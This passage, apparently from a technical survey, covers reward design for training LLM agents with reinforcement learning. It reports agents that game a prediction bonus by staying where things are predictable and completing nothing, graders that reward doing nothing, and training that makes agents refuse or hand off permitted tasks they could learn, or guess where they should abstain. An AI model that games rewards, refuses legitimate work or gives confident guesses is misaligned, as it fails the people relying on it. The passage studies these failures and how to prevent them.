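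At every step the agent also predicted a few features of what it would see next, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program checked the prediction against the game's next message and gave it a score Φₜ between 0 and 1. The bonus was the change in that score, multiplied by a coefficient λ, usually 0.1:

bonus at step t = λ · (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

Over a whole rollout, these bonuses also telescope to λ · (Φ_T − Φ₀), where T is the last step, so they can change the total reward by at most 0.1, which is 1% of the reward for success.

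The guarantee doesn't apply, however, because Φ here scores the agent's own prediction rather than the state of the game. The agent can raise Φ by going where predictions are easy. Φ also isn't zero at the end, so the agent keeps a small part of the bonus. Judging by totals alone, neither departure could do much damage.

The damage came from how the software computes advantages. It treats every step as a separate sample and takes the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in a group, up to 200 for four rollouts of 50 steps. A rise in the prediction score and the fall that later cancels it therefore get separate advantages and are never added together.

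Suppose all four rollouts fail, and the prediction score changes on only four of the 200 steps, giving bonuses of +0.1 twice and −0.1 twice. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.014, so dividing by the standard deviation gives those steps advantages of about +7.1 and −7.1. As with the lookup bonus, a smaller coefficient wouldn't help, since the advantages would still be about ±7.1 with λ at 0.01. In the real runs, advantages in all-fail groups reached 5 to 9 in either direction, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

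Wang's general version adds the penalty for invalid actions. In an all-fail group, let sᵢ be the unscaled prediction bonus of sample i, pᵢ its penalty, and σ the standard deviation of the combined reward:

Aᵢ = [λ · (sᵢ − mean of s) − (pᵢ − mean of p)] / σ

Changing λ affects the result only when the bonuses and penalties vary by similar amounts. If the bonuses vary much more, σ is close to λ times the standard deviation of s, so λ cancels. If the penalties vary much more, the bonus hardly matters, so λ has little effect.

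A true potential, which depends only on the state and ends at zero, would lose its guarantee under the same calculation. The proof relies on adding up each rollout's gains and losses, but this software standardizes them separately at each step. Wang didn't test such a potential.

### How the agents collapsed

The 4-billion-parameter model collapsed at every coefficient λ that Wang tried. At 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2, with no trend. These results alone don't show whether the prediction bonus or the penalty for invalid actions caused the collapse, since λ would cancel in either case. But agents trained with the same penalty and without the bonus didn't collapse.

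At λ = 0.1, the larger two models did better for a while than agents without the bonus had done at the same stage:

| Model | Early peak in success | Decline begins | First check at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | none | step 15–20 | step 30 |
| 4 billion | 34.4% at step 25 | about step 45 | step 85 |
| 8 billion | 40.6% at step 20 | about step 48 | step 65 |

Wang had predicted that the largest model would last longest, but it did not. The revised explanation is that the outcome depends on which a model learns first, the task or how to be predictable, and the largest model learns both quickly.

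All three ended up predicting the next observation perfectly, using all 50 steps and completing no tasks. In Wang's replays, a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per game, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent of the same size, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. Only 0.5% of the collapsed agent's actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy one, so a developer who monitored only valid actions and prediction accuracy would have seen an improvement. The study's title comes from an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise doesn't simply stay in a dark room.

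The collapse reinforces itself because an agent that stays where things are predictable succeeds less often, which produces more groups containing only failures, where the prediction bonus determines the advantage. In two runs where Wang measured the share of all-fail groups, it climbed to 100% and stayed there, while in healthy runs it fell to about 25%. Larger groups didn't prevent the collapse. With the total number of rollouts held fixed, success reached zero at step 85 with 4 rollouts per group, step 135 with 8, and step 80 with 16.

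### Which changes prevented the collapse

Wang then changed one part of the training at a time for the 4-billion-parameter model. The middle column averages the last six checks during training, each on 32 games, and the last column is a single test of the final agent on 140 games:

| Training | End of training | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction bonus | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction bonus | 1.0% | 0.7% |
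| Bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Bonus, leaving out all-fail groups | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Bonus, standardized separately and capped | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| Bonus only for rises in the prediction score | 28.1% | 32.1% |
| Bonus, withdrawn early | 40.1% | not run |
| Random bonus with the same variance | 23.4% | not run |

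Without the division, the prediction bonus did no harm but also added nothing, since the agent trained without it did at least as well.

Leaving out all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, but it discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each update. The household collapse therefore occurred only when the bonus, the division and the all-fail groups were all present. Standardizing the bonus separately and capping its share of the advantage at λ reduced the distortion but did not remove it, because the division still magnified very small differences up to the cap.

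The random bonus lowered success by 26 points, which shows that variation alone can do damage. But the agent never got stuck at zero, presumably because nothing it did could raise the bonus. Rewarding only increases in the prediction score kept the agent below the baseline throughout. Its predictions levelled off at 92% accuracy but continued to fluctuate, so it could keep getting rewards for small increases without lasting improvement.

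Two other bonuses caused no collapse. One rewarded the agent's stated confidence, which soon stayed high all the time. The other rewarded correct answers to questions about what the agent had seen. The agent trained with this bonus scored 44.3% in the final test, about the same as the average agent without a bonus.

Results from other algorithms suggest the same cause. GiGPO, which also divides by the standard deviation within a small group of attempts at one task, also collapsed. PPO and RLOO did not collapse, ending at 37.5% and 40.6%. REINFORCE++, which standardizes over the whole batch instead of within each group, reached 48.4%.

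Withdrawing the bonus worked only when it was done early. Wang gradually reduced the bonus weight λ to zero in two runs. On the slow schedule, the agent began to decline when λ had fallen to about 0.068, and then collapsed. It didn't recover even in the last 30 or so steps, when the bonus was almost gone. On the fast schedule, λ reached zero while the agent was still making its early gains, and the agent ended at 40.1%.

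No later correction worked. In one run, Wang removed the division 70 steps after success had first reached zero. The advantages fell to about 0.1, but success was still 0% at all 11 checks over the next 50 steps. Because every rollout failed, the task reward provided no signal that could help the agent recover.

Three signs together gave some warning of collapse: entropy had fallen, prediction accuracy had reached 95%, and rollouts were using at least 95% of the allowed steps. On runs that Wang hadn't used to set these thresholds, the rule detected all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead. It raised one false alarm among eleven runs that did not collapse. Entropy alone would have raised more.

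### The same predictions as a training target

Wang also used the correct predictions in a different way. Instead of rewarding the agent for a good prediction, an extra supervised update trained it to write the correct one, and the task reward stayed as it was. To find out whether the content mattered, other agents got useless targets, such as correct predictions shuffled between steps. The final test gave these success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model, with blanks where Wang reports no result:

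| Extra training target | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 40.7% | 48.6% |
| Correct predictions | 68.6% | 57.9% | 52.1% |
| Shuffled predictions | 81.4% | 67.9% | |
| Random words in the prediction format | 87.1% | | |
| Random words without the format | 67.9% | | |
| None, but twice as many passes over the data | 48.6% | | |

Training on correct predictions seemed to help, but training on shuffled ones helped at least as much, so the benefit can't have come from learning how the game works. Wang attributes it to a stabilizing effect of the supervised update itself. Extra computation doesn't explain it, because doubling the passes over the data gained little. Random disturbances to the updates didn't help either. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because a third run with shuffled predictions finished training at 48.9%, no better than the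 agents with no extra target.

The method became unreliable with 8 billion parameters. Two of three runs with correct predictions ended at zero, and the third reached 85.0%. A single run with shuffled predictions reached 79.3%. Halving the weight of the correct predictions prevented the failure of one run. These collapses happened without any prediction bonus, so the division by the standard deviation can't have caused them.

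### How far the result extends

Wang repeated the main comparison in WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent searches for a product and buys it. In a small version of the store, the prediction bonus reduced success at the end of training from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division brought it back to 59.4%. In the full version, the bonus reduced success from 29.2% to 0.5%. WebShop gives partial scores, so failed attempts seldom tie. The bonus can evidently dominate even without all-fail groups, as long as the task's own scores vary little within a group. The supervised update was less consistent here. In the final test, one run scored 3 points above the baseline and another scored 14 points below.

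The only sign that a prediction bonus might help came from a third environment, built so that Wang could calculate how much of the hidden situation the predicted features revealed. When the features revealed about half of it, a 1.7-billion-parameter agent trained with the bonus, and without dividing by the standard deviation, succeeded in 34.3% of games, against 10.7% for an agent with no bonus. But the no-bonus agent's training did divide by the standard deviation, so the bonus may not account for the whole difference.

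The collapse itself is well supported. It occurred in all eleven runs that kept the prediction bonus and the ordinary division, apart from those in the third environment, where agents succeeded too rarely for a collapse to show. The algebra also implies that changing the coefficient should make no difference. Wang recorded predictions before the runs finished and reports the ones that failed.

The smaller differences are less certain. Wang worked alone and used one family of small models, one kind of prediction and a quarter of the usual training budget. Most variants had only one run, and repeated runs of the healthy 4-billion-parameter agents differed by 4 to 17 points. The agent rewarded for its confidence scored 49.5% at the end of training but 38.6% in the final test. A gap of ten points between two rows of these tables may therefore mean little.

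## Replacing the turn-level reward with the task reward during training

A turn-level reward is most useful before the agent can complete the task and most likely to do harm afterwards, so a developer can start training with it and then remove it. In the first stage, the agent earns both turn-level rewards and the terminal reward. Once enough groups contain both successes and failures, training continues on the terminal reward alone, which can come from a program or a judge. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) applies the same order to reasoning problems, first rewarding the process and then giving the final answer a reward of 0 or 1.

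### Deciding when to switch

The share of mixed groups, those with at least one success and one failure, indicates whether the terminal reward can take over. If each of the G rollouts in a group succeeds with probability p, the share is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts per group, half the groups are mixed when p is about 8%. At a success rate of 1%, bringing the share of tied groups (all successes or all failures) below 5% takes at least 299 rollouts per task, a figure *Explorer-Zero* (2026) also gives. At a success rate of 32%, eight rollouts are enough.

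To decide when to switch to the task reward, the developer has to count the groups of rollouts that vary in outcome, rather than in total reward. In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to handle spoken customer-service calls, with a group of four rollouts per task. Under the terminal reward, only 16% of groups had any variation in reward. Adding 0.1 for each successful tool call and subtracting 0.1 for each failed one raised this to 99.6%. A developer who counted by total reward would therefore have had reason to switch almost immediately, when the terminal reward still gave no signal on most tasks.

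On the airline desk, the count should also separate tasks that need a change to the database from those that don't. Suppose 62 of 100 tasks need one, and the agent correctly leaves the database alone in 60% of its attempts at the other 38. With eight rollouts per task, the expected numbers of mixed groups are:

| Success on tasks that need a change | Mixed groups, change needed | Mixed groups, no change needed | Total |
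|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 37.3 | 37.8 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 37.3 | 42.1 |
| 10% | 35.3 | 37.3 | 72.6 |

In the first row, more than a third of the groups are mixed, but in nearly all of them the successful rollouts are the ones that refused or handed off. Switching to the terminal reward at that point would mainly train the agent to leave bookings alone. By the third row, more than half of the tasks that need a change also give a signal, so the terminal reward can train the agent both to change bookings and to leave them alone.

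A threshold of half is reasonable but untested. The experiments below switched at preset steps or when progress levelled off. If a judge supplies the terminal reward, the developer also needs a pass mark, because two failed conversations with scores of 2 and 3 would otherwise count as a mixed group.

### Switching too early

Two experiments on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent uses search tools to plan a trip within a customer's constraints, tested a gradual switch. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, trained Qwen3 models, and Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained Qwen2.5 models that had first learned from demonstrations. The dense reward in both was partial credit for the finished plan, so these are tests of switching but not of turn-level rewards. The staged runs began with credit for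 each constraint, moved to credit for satisfying whole categories of constraints, and ended with credit only for complete success:

| Model | Partial credit throughout | Success only | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.9% | 0% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.3% | 44.3% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.0% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

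Qwen3-8B never produced a successful plan before training, and all five of its success-only runs collapsed. Its staged runs switched away from the densest reward after 100 of 500 steps. They didn't collapse, but they ended well below the runs that kept partial credit. This is consistent with switching too early, although Zhu and colleagues tried only one schedule for this model. With partial credit throughout 3,000 steps of training, the model reached 56.4%, so it still had much to learn from that reward when the staged runs switched.

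The demonstrations explain why success-only training worked for much smaller models. They raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate to 6.9%. If success were spread evenly, about 44% of groups of eight would then contain both successes and failures. But Qwen3-32B also learned from success alone after starting at 0.6%, which would make only about 5% of groups mixed under the same assumption. A low share of mixed groups is therefore a warning sign, but some models can still learn.

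Any benefit from staging is small. The differences for Qwen3-32B were not statistically significant, and Wu and colleagues report only one figure per setting, so gaps of two or three points for their smaller models may be noise. For the 7-billion-parameter model, staging gave the worst result of the three. That model did keep more of its ability to answer unrelated search questions with staging (41.1%) than with partial credit throughout (36.7%), but the reverse was true for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

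### Switching too late

Suppose the first stage has taught the airline agent to retrieve the booking, search for flights and then hand off in every rollout. When the developer removes the turn-level rewards, all eight rollouts get 0 because none contains the booking change that would have earned a 1. The terminal reward therefore can't move the agent toward making that change. Wang's household agents had this problem when the prediction bonus faded slowly, but removing it earlier worked.

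Even when some rollouts in a group succeed and others fail, the terminal reward can't discourage a habit they all share, such as repeating the same lookup five times. A developer therefore needs to check that both actions and outcomes vary within groups. Saving the model at several points in the first stage lets the developer go back and switch to the task reward earlier.

*Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) also found that timing matters, in simulations of a simple learner that can settle on quitting. Schedules that adapted to the learner's progress could outperform ones that changed at a constant rate.

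### When to keep the turn-level reward

There was little reason to remove the partial credit in the travel experiments. Each request in *Planner-R1* has at least one feasible plan, and a plan that satisfies every constraint earns the maximum reward at all three stages, so the best policy stays the same. Removing a reward matters more when an agent can keep collecting it while failing the task, as with a bonus for every lookup.

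Fan and colleagues kept their tool-call reward throughout training, although an agent could earn it by making needless calls. On a separately built voice benchmark, success rose from 24% to 53% overall and from 24% to 62% on airline tasks. The average number of turns fell from 26 to 24, so the agent wasn't prolonging its conversations. They compared the trained agent only with the untrained model, so the results don't show whether removing the reward partway through training would have worked better.

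Even an accurate turn-level reward can be worth replacing if it takes too much compute. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored steps in mathematics solutions by having the model finish each partial solution four times. These continuations made up 91% of the generated text. After equal numbers of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way was 1.5 points ahead of one trained on final answers. With equal amounts of generated text, it had made 50 updates instead of 584 and was 14.3 points behind. At equal training time, it was 7.8 points behind. A program that checks tool calls uses almost no compute, so this argument applies mainly to rewards that need extra model output.

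### Learning from a copy trained on dense rewards

Reward-Swap Policy Optimization, or RSPO, avoids the choice of a switching point by keeping dense rewards out of the main policy's updates altogether. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, train a temporary copy on the dense reward and use it only to find rollouts that the main policy might miss. One cycle works as follows:

1. Copy the main policy and train the copy for three updates on dense rewards.
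2. Let the copy attempt 28 tasks, eight times each.
3. Discard the dense scores, give each rollout its task reward, and store it.
4. Train the main policy for three updates on task rewards. Each batch covers 16 tasks, with the main policy's own rollouts for 14 and stored rollouts for two, or one part in eight.
5. Empty the store and make a new copy from the updated policy.

On the airline desk, the copy might earn a high dense score by finding the right flight and then handing off. After relabelling, that rollout gets a reward of 0. RSPO picks the stored rollouts with the highest task rewards, so it would choose a rollout in which the copy changed the booking over this one.

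The stored rollouts come from a different policy, which complicates clipping. Ordinary clipping divides an action's current probability by its probability before the update, and limits how far this ratio moves from its starting value of 1. For a stored rollout, the algorithm divides by the copy's probability instead, so the ratio may start far from 1. RSPO therefore centres the permitted range on the starting ratio.

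A 3-billion-parameter model, trained to score each step so that the scores add up to the final result, supplied the dense rewards. PPO used the individual scores, but GRPO and GiGPO used only their sum, so they didn't credit each turn separately.

Liu and colleagues tested RSPO on the household tasks of ALFWorld and the online store of WebShop. Average success rates over three runs, without and with RSPO, were:

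| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 69.0% → 74.7% | 65.1% → 70.6% |
| 1.5 billion, PPO | 68.0% → 76.6% | 57.3% → 69.3% |
| 1.5 billion, GiGPO | 88.8% → 90.4% | 67.4% → 75.3% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 78.4% → 80.2% | 68.5% → 75.0% |
| 7 billion, PPO | 80.7% → 83.1% | 70.6% → 74.0% |
| 7 billion, GiGPO | 92.4% → 95.3% | 75.3% → 77.3% |

Several gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but all twelve are in the same direction. The method also uses more rollouts than ordinary GRPO. Each update of the main policy uses the same number, but the copy needs its own. Counting those, a cycle uses 896 rollouts, compared with 384 for three ordinary GRPO updates.

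The gain doesn't seem to come from extra rollouts alone. When the copy also trained on task rewards, with everything else unchanged, the 1.5-billion-parameter GRPO agent reached 64.1% on WebShop, about the same as without RSPO. Using stored rollouts from the main policy's own past gave 57.0%, and choosing stored rollouts at random gave 12.8%, probably because most of the early ones had failed.

Liu and colleagues trained a WebShop agent on the dense reward alone to find out whether it conflicted with the task. The dense reward rose steadily, while the success rate rose at first and then fell. This shows that the two eventually conflict, but it doesn't measure how often they conflict on individual rollouts.

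The same conflict limits how long the copy can train. In a separate set of WebShop runs, GRPO scored 61.7% and RSPO scored 66.4%. Training the copy for five or ten updates per cycle instead of three reduced RSPO's score to 61.7%, and raising the stored share from one-eighth to one-quarter reduced it to 54.7%. Adding a lot of noise to the dense reward also removed RSPO's gain, reducing its score to 60.9%.

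RSPO hasn't been shown to help an agent that never succeeds, since ordinary GRPO already learned both tasks it was tested on. If the copy never succeeded either, relabelling would give all its rollouts a reward of zero.

### Delaying a penalty until the agent can do the task

A developer may need the opposite order, with the task reward first, when the extra reward discourages an action. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions with a search tool. Rewarded only for their answers, the agents soon searched for almost every question, including ones they could answer from memory. A fixed penalty for searching reduced searches too much, and training collapsed at around step 250.

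SAAS first trains the agent on answer quality alone. When its score on separate validation questions stops improving, a penalty takes effect that depends on what the agent can currently do. For each question, the agent makes four attempts without the search tool and four with it:

- If at least two attempts without search are correct, every search costs 0.05.
- If none are correct without search but at least one is with it, only searches beyond the fewest in any correct attempt cost 0.05.
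- In all other cases, searching is free.

The penalty applies only to fully correct answers. With a limit of five searches, a correct answer always earns at least 0.75, so the agent can't gain by skipping a search it needs and giving a wrong answer.

Average accuracy and searches per question for Qwen2.5-3B, over seven sets of questions, were:

| Training | Accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 46.5% | 2.26 |
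| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 |
| SAAS with the penalty from the start | 40.9% | 0.95 |

Delaying the penalty preserved almost all of the accuracy with half the searches. Without a delay, accuracy fell surprisingly far for such a small penalty, which may be due to normalization. If four correct attempts with the tool use one, one, one and three searches, their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the last one an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had been the only failure.

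With fewer searches, accuracy fell more on harder questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, searches fell from 2.94 to 0.97 and average accuracy fell from 50.2% to 48.7%, but accuracy fell by four points on HotpotQA, where questions need several facts. On the airline desk, a developer could similarly delay a penalty for long conversations until the agent can change bookings. Rewards for saying "I don't know" may need a delay for the same reason.

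If training switches rewards when progress levels off, the switch can happen before the agent has learned anything, because a reward curve stuck at zero is also flat. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), which trains simulated robots on the task before adding rewards for how they behave, switches at a plateau only if the agent has improved on a random policy.

### What model developers disclose

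Moonshot's training of Kimi K2.5 is the clearest public example of a developer removing auxiliary rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, Moonshot trained a coordinating agent to divide work among sub-agents. The agent's reward combined the task result with one term for running sub-agents in parallel and another for getting them to finish. Moonshot states that it gradually reduced the weights of both extra terms to zero so that the final policy optimizes the task itself. According to the survey, the public material lacks the detail on data, optimizer and comparison runs needed to reproduce the method.

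*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter agent, describes an outcome reward for complete success and a process reward that ranks failed rollouts by how close they came. As the agent improves and fewer rollouts fail, the process reward should affect fewer of them without a scheduled switch. An agent that still fails on every attempt would continue to train on the ranking alone, even if the ranking places a tidy hand-off above a risky attempt.

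The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that used only rewards a program can check. A program could check the result of every training task, so Mellum2's developers didn't need a trained reward model, whose errors could have dominated the gradient.

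## When refusing or handing off is the best-paid action

A penalty for harmful mistakes can lead an agent to give up on tasks that it could have learned to do. Suppose the airline agent earns 1 for a correct booking change and loses λ for a harmful one, such as cancelling the wrong ticket. A safe action, such as handing off to a human, earns h. If the agent succeeds with probability p and does harm the rest of the time, its expected reward for acting is:

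p − λ(1 − p) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Acting earns more than the safe action only if:

p > (h + λ) / (1 + λ)

When h is 0, the threshold is λ / (1 + λ). This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper on when a classifier should decline to answer. If λ is 1, the penalty for an error equals the reward for a success, and the agent should act whenever it is more likely than not to succeed. If λ is 4, it should act only when its chance of success is above 80%.

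If λ = 4 and an agent succeeds with 60% of customers, acting earns an average of 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1 per customer, while handing off earns 0. If the agent can't tell which customers it will get wrong, it does best to hand off all of them. With practice, it might have reached 95% success, where acting earns 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75. But training makes handing off more likely, and an agent that hands off gets no practice at changing bookings.

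The same rule works well for an agent that can tell easy cases from hard ones. Suppose the 60% is an average, with a success rate of 95% on half the customers and 25% on the other half. An agent that hands off only the hard half earns 0.375 per customer, more than it would by always acting or always handing off. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proves under simplifying assumptions that the best policy for passing a task to a stronger model is a threshold of this kind, which can change as the task goes on. The proof treats the agent's ability as fixed, but training is supposed to improve it.

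### Whether the agent improves in time

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested Chow's rule by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ. The model started at about 70% accuracy, so the rule predicts that abstaining becomes the better choice when λ exceeds 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. With λ at four times that threshold, the model learned to abstain on at least 99% of problems, including ones it had always solved before, where answering would have earned more.

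At a penalty of about 2.9, the threshold was 74%, slightly above the model's starting accuracy, but the model kept answering. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to two competing effects of training. Attempts become rarer because their expected reward is too low, but the remaining ones become more accurate. If accuracy passes the threshold before the attempts stop, the agent recovers.

Their best evidence for the race comes from logic puzzles with a similar choice. The model could get a sure 0.6 for an unproved false claim, or about 0.74 for a correct refutation that a program could check. At first, 77% of its attempts at refutation were correct, so an attempt earned about 0.57 on average. In all four runs with these rewards, refutations became less common and then recovered. By the end, the model gave one on 68% to 85% of the puzzles, and the accuracy of its attempts had risen to about 86%.

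In four control runs, refutations were rewarded at random 77% of the time, whether or not they were correct. Attempts were worth the same as before, but improving earned nothing, and refutations fell to 1% or less in every run. So avoiding collapse depended on the model improving and being rewarded for it. Improvement could prevent collapse only when an attempt was already worth nearly as much as the guaranteed reward. When it was worth 80% of that reward or less, every run collapsed.

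A developer can therefore start with a lower penalty and raise it later. On harder puzzles, three runs that started at an unfavourable payoff ended with refutations on 20% to 47% of puzzles. When the model first trained with a reward only for valid proofs and refutations, its success rate rose from 66% to 77%, then reached 78% to 82% after training at the same unfavourable payoff. For the airline agent with 60% success, a penalty of 1 would give acting an average reward of 0.2 per customer, so the agent would keep practising. The developer could raise the penalty to 4 once the success rate was safely above 80%.

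### How a small reward for handing off moves the threshold

A developer may also give the safe action a reward of its own, perhaps to encourage an agent that never hands off. The reward h raises the threshold by h / (1 + λ), so it matters most when errors cost little:

| Penalty for an error, λ | h = 0 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 4 | 80% | 82% | 90% |

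With no penalty, a reward of 0.1 for handing off makes it the better choice for an agent that succeeds 5% of the time. With a penalty of λ = 4, the same reward raises the success rate below which handing off is better by only two points. A reward of 0.8 would raise that threshold to 96%, so even the fully trained agent, which succeeds 95% of the time, would score higher by handing off.

The reward for a hand-off can also be high because the human is good at the job. Suppose the agent gets credit for the final result even when the human produces it, and each hand-off reduces the reward by c. If the human succeeds with probability q, acting has the higher expected reward only if the agent's own success probability p is greater than q − c / (1 + λ). With q = 95%, c = 0.1 and λ = 4, the agent would have to succeed more than 93% of the time. This is sensible for an airline that wants the best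 result today, but a new agent trained this way would get very little practice.

### Graders that pay for doing nothing

Sometimes a grader rewards inaction even though no one chose a value for h. This is how the do-nothing agent passed the 38% of airline tasks in which the rulebook forbids the request. In the same audit of agent benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues found that only 6% of the retail tasks involve such requests. They found a similar flaw in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, where a judge model accepts an empty reply to questions that have no answer.

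Zhu and colleagues didn't train an agent on these benchmarks, but the scores imply how often an agent must succeed before acting gets a higher reward than doing nothing, if a developer uses such a grader as the terminal reward. On the airline tasks, an agent that does nothing averages 0.38. An agent that tries to change every booking, and succeeds on a share p of the tasks that need a change, averages 0.62p, so it does better only if p is above 61%. On the retail tasks, the threshold is about 6%. An agent that can recognize forbidden requests would outscore both, but it first has to learn to recognize them.

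Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, ran an experiment close to this situation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a Wikipedia search tool, and mixed in questions that had no answer, where refusing was correct. One set of runs started from the ordinary model and another from a model that had first learned from 5,000 demonstrations. They then tested the agents on ordinary questions:

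| Unanswerable share in training | Refusals, no demonstrations | Accuracy, no demonstrations | Refusals, after demonstrations | Accuracy, after demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

Without demonstrations, a mixture with 30% unanswerable questions led the agent to refuse more than half the time. After demonstrations, the same mixture had almost no effect on refusals. The threshold helps explain the difference, because an agent that already searches well loses more reward by refusing. It doesn't explain why the better agent failed to learn to refuse just the unanswerable questions, where refusing would have earned it more reward.

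### What happens when only correct answers pay

Developers add rewards for abstaining because the usual reward makes agents abstain too little. It gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so h, λ and the threshold are all 0. Any guess with a chance of being right then has a higher expected reward than "I don't know", so training teaches the agent to guess instead.

*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with a published search agent that another team had trained from it using rewards for correctness. Both had instructions to say "I don't know" if they couldn't solve the question. Out of 80 questions, the original model did so on 15 (18.75%) and the trained one on about three (3.65%). Accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25%, but precision, the share of attempted answers that were correct, rose only from 50.8% to 53.2%. The trained agent solved more questions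 but also guessed at many that the original would have declined.

A larger experiment found the same effect. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *ECHOSPEC*, deleted the evidence for a set of questions from the search index, so that the right response was to abstain. Qwen2.5-7B abstained 47% of the time before training. After 100 training steps with a reward for exactly matching the answer, it abstained 3% to 14% of the time across three runs.

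Some of the lost abstention was excessive caution. Every model that Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available, so before training the model declined many questions whose answers it could have looked up. Rewarding correct answers removed this caution, but it also removed most of the justified refusals, so users would get a confident guess where they previously got a warning.

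A penalty for wrong answers can preserve abstention without causing collapse. *TruthRL* (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. It reports that abstention fell almost to zero when only correct answers were rewarded, but remained at a useful level with the penalty. Abstention became rarer on questions where some rollout was correct and more common where none was, as a developer would want.

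*TIAR* (2026) criticizes using the same threshold for every question, and makes the reward for abstaining depend on the group's success rate. At a success rate p, abstaining earns 1 − 2p, which ranges from 1 if every attempt fails to −1 if all succeed, while answering earns 2p − 1 on average. The two rewards are still equal at 50%, so the change strengthens the incentive on each side of the threshold without moving it.

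### Paying a search agent for "I don't know"

As a first correction, Liu and colleagues gave "I don't know" a reward of 0.5, but only when none of the eight rollouts for a question was correct. This condition should have limited the reward to questions beyond the agent's ability. However, the agent began to say "I don't know" by default on difficult questions, and its accuracy improved less than with the ordinary reward.

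The condition for rewarding "I don't know" becomes easier to meet as more rollouts give up. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If all eight rollouts attempt an answer, they all fail 43% of the time. If four say "I don't know", the other four all fail 66% of the time. If only one attempts an answer, it fails 90% of the time.

BAPO, their method, keeps the reward of 0.5 and the condition but adds restrictions:

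- While the agent's accuracy is still improving, the reward is off, unless "I don't know" falls below 5% of responses.
- Once accuracy on separate validation questions has stopped improving for five steps, the reward takes full effect. If a group contains no correct answer, the agent also gets up to two more rounds of attempts, until it finds one or says "I don't know".
- Even at this stage, the reward stays off for any question on which the eight rollouts give at least four different answers, since the agent is still exploring.

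They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 5,000 questions and compared BAPO with GRPO on correctness alone, averaging over four sets of questions. The GRPO agents never abstained, so their accuracy and precision were the same:

| Model | Accuracy and precision, GRPO | Accuracy, BAPO | Precision, BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.1% | 44.8% | 52.9% |
| 7 billion | 51.7% | 50.5% | 57.8% |
| 14 billion | 56.6% | 54.0% | 65.7% |

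Precision rose by 6 to 9 points, and accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points. In the 14-billion-parameter run, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 20% to 5% over the first 60 steps, while the agent was learning to search, and then rose to more than 25%.

The BAPO agents' refusals were better than random but far from perfect. Liu and colleagues found that the matching GRPO agents failed all five attempts at about three-quarters of the questions that the BAPO agents declined. The GRPO agents' ordinary error rates were 43% to 55%, so the BAPO agents were declining harder questions than average. But the same base model could learn to answer the other quarter of the declined questions.

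Removing parts of the method from the smallest model shows how much the restrictions matter:

| Reward for "I don't know" | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 52.8% |
| Without the check for varied answers | 20.4% | 43.3% | 52.0% |
| Without that check or the delay | 35.2% | 37.8% | 56.0% |
| Always 0.5 | 53.1% | 30.6% | 62.4% |

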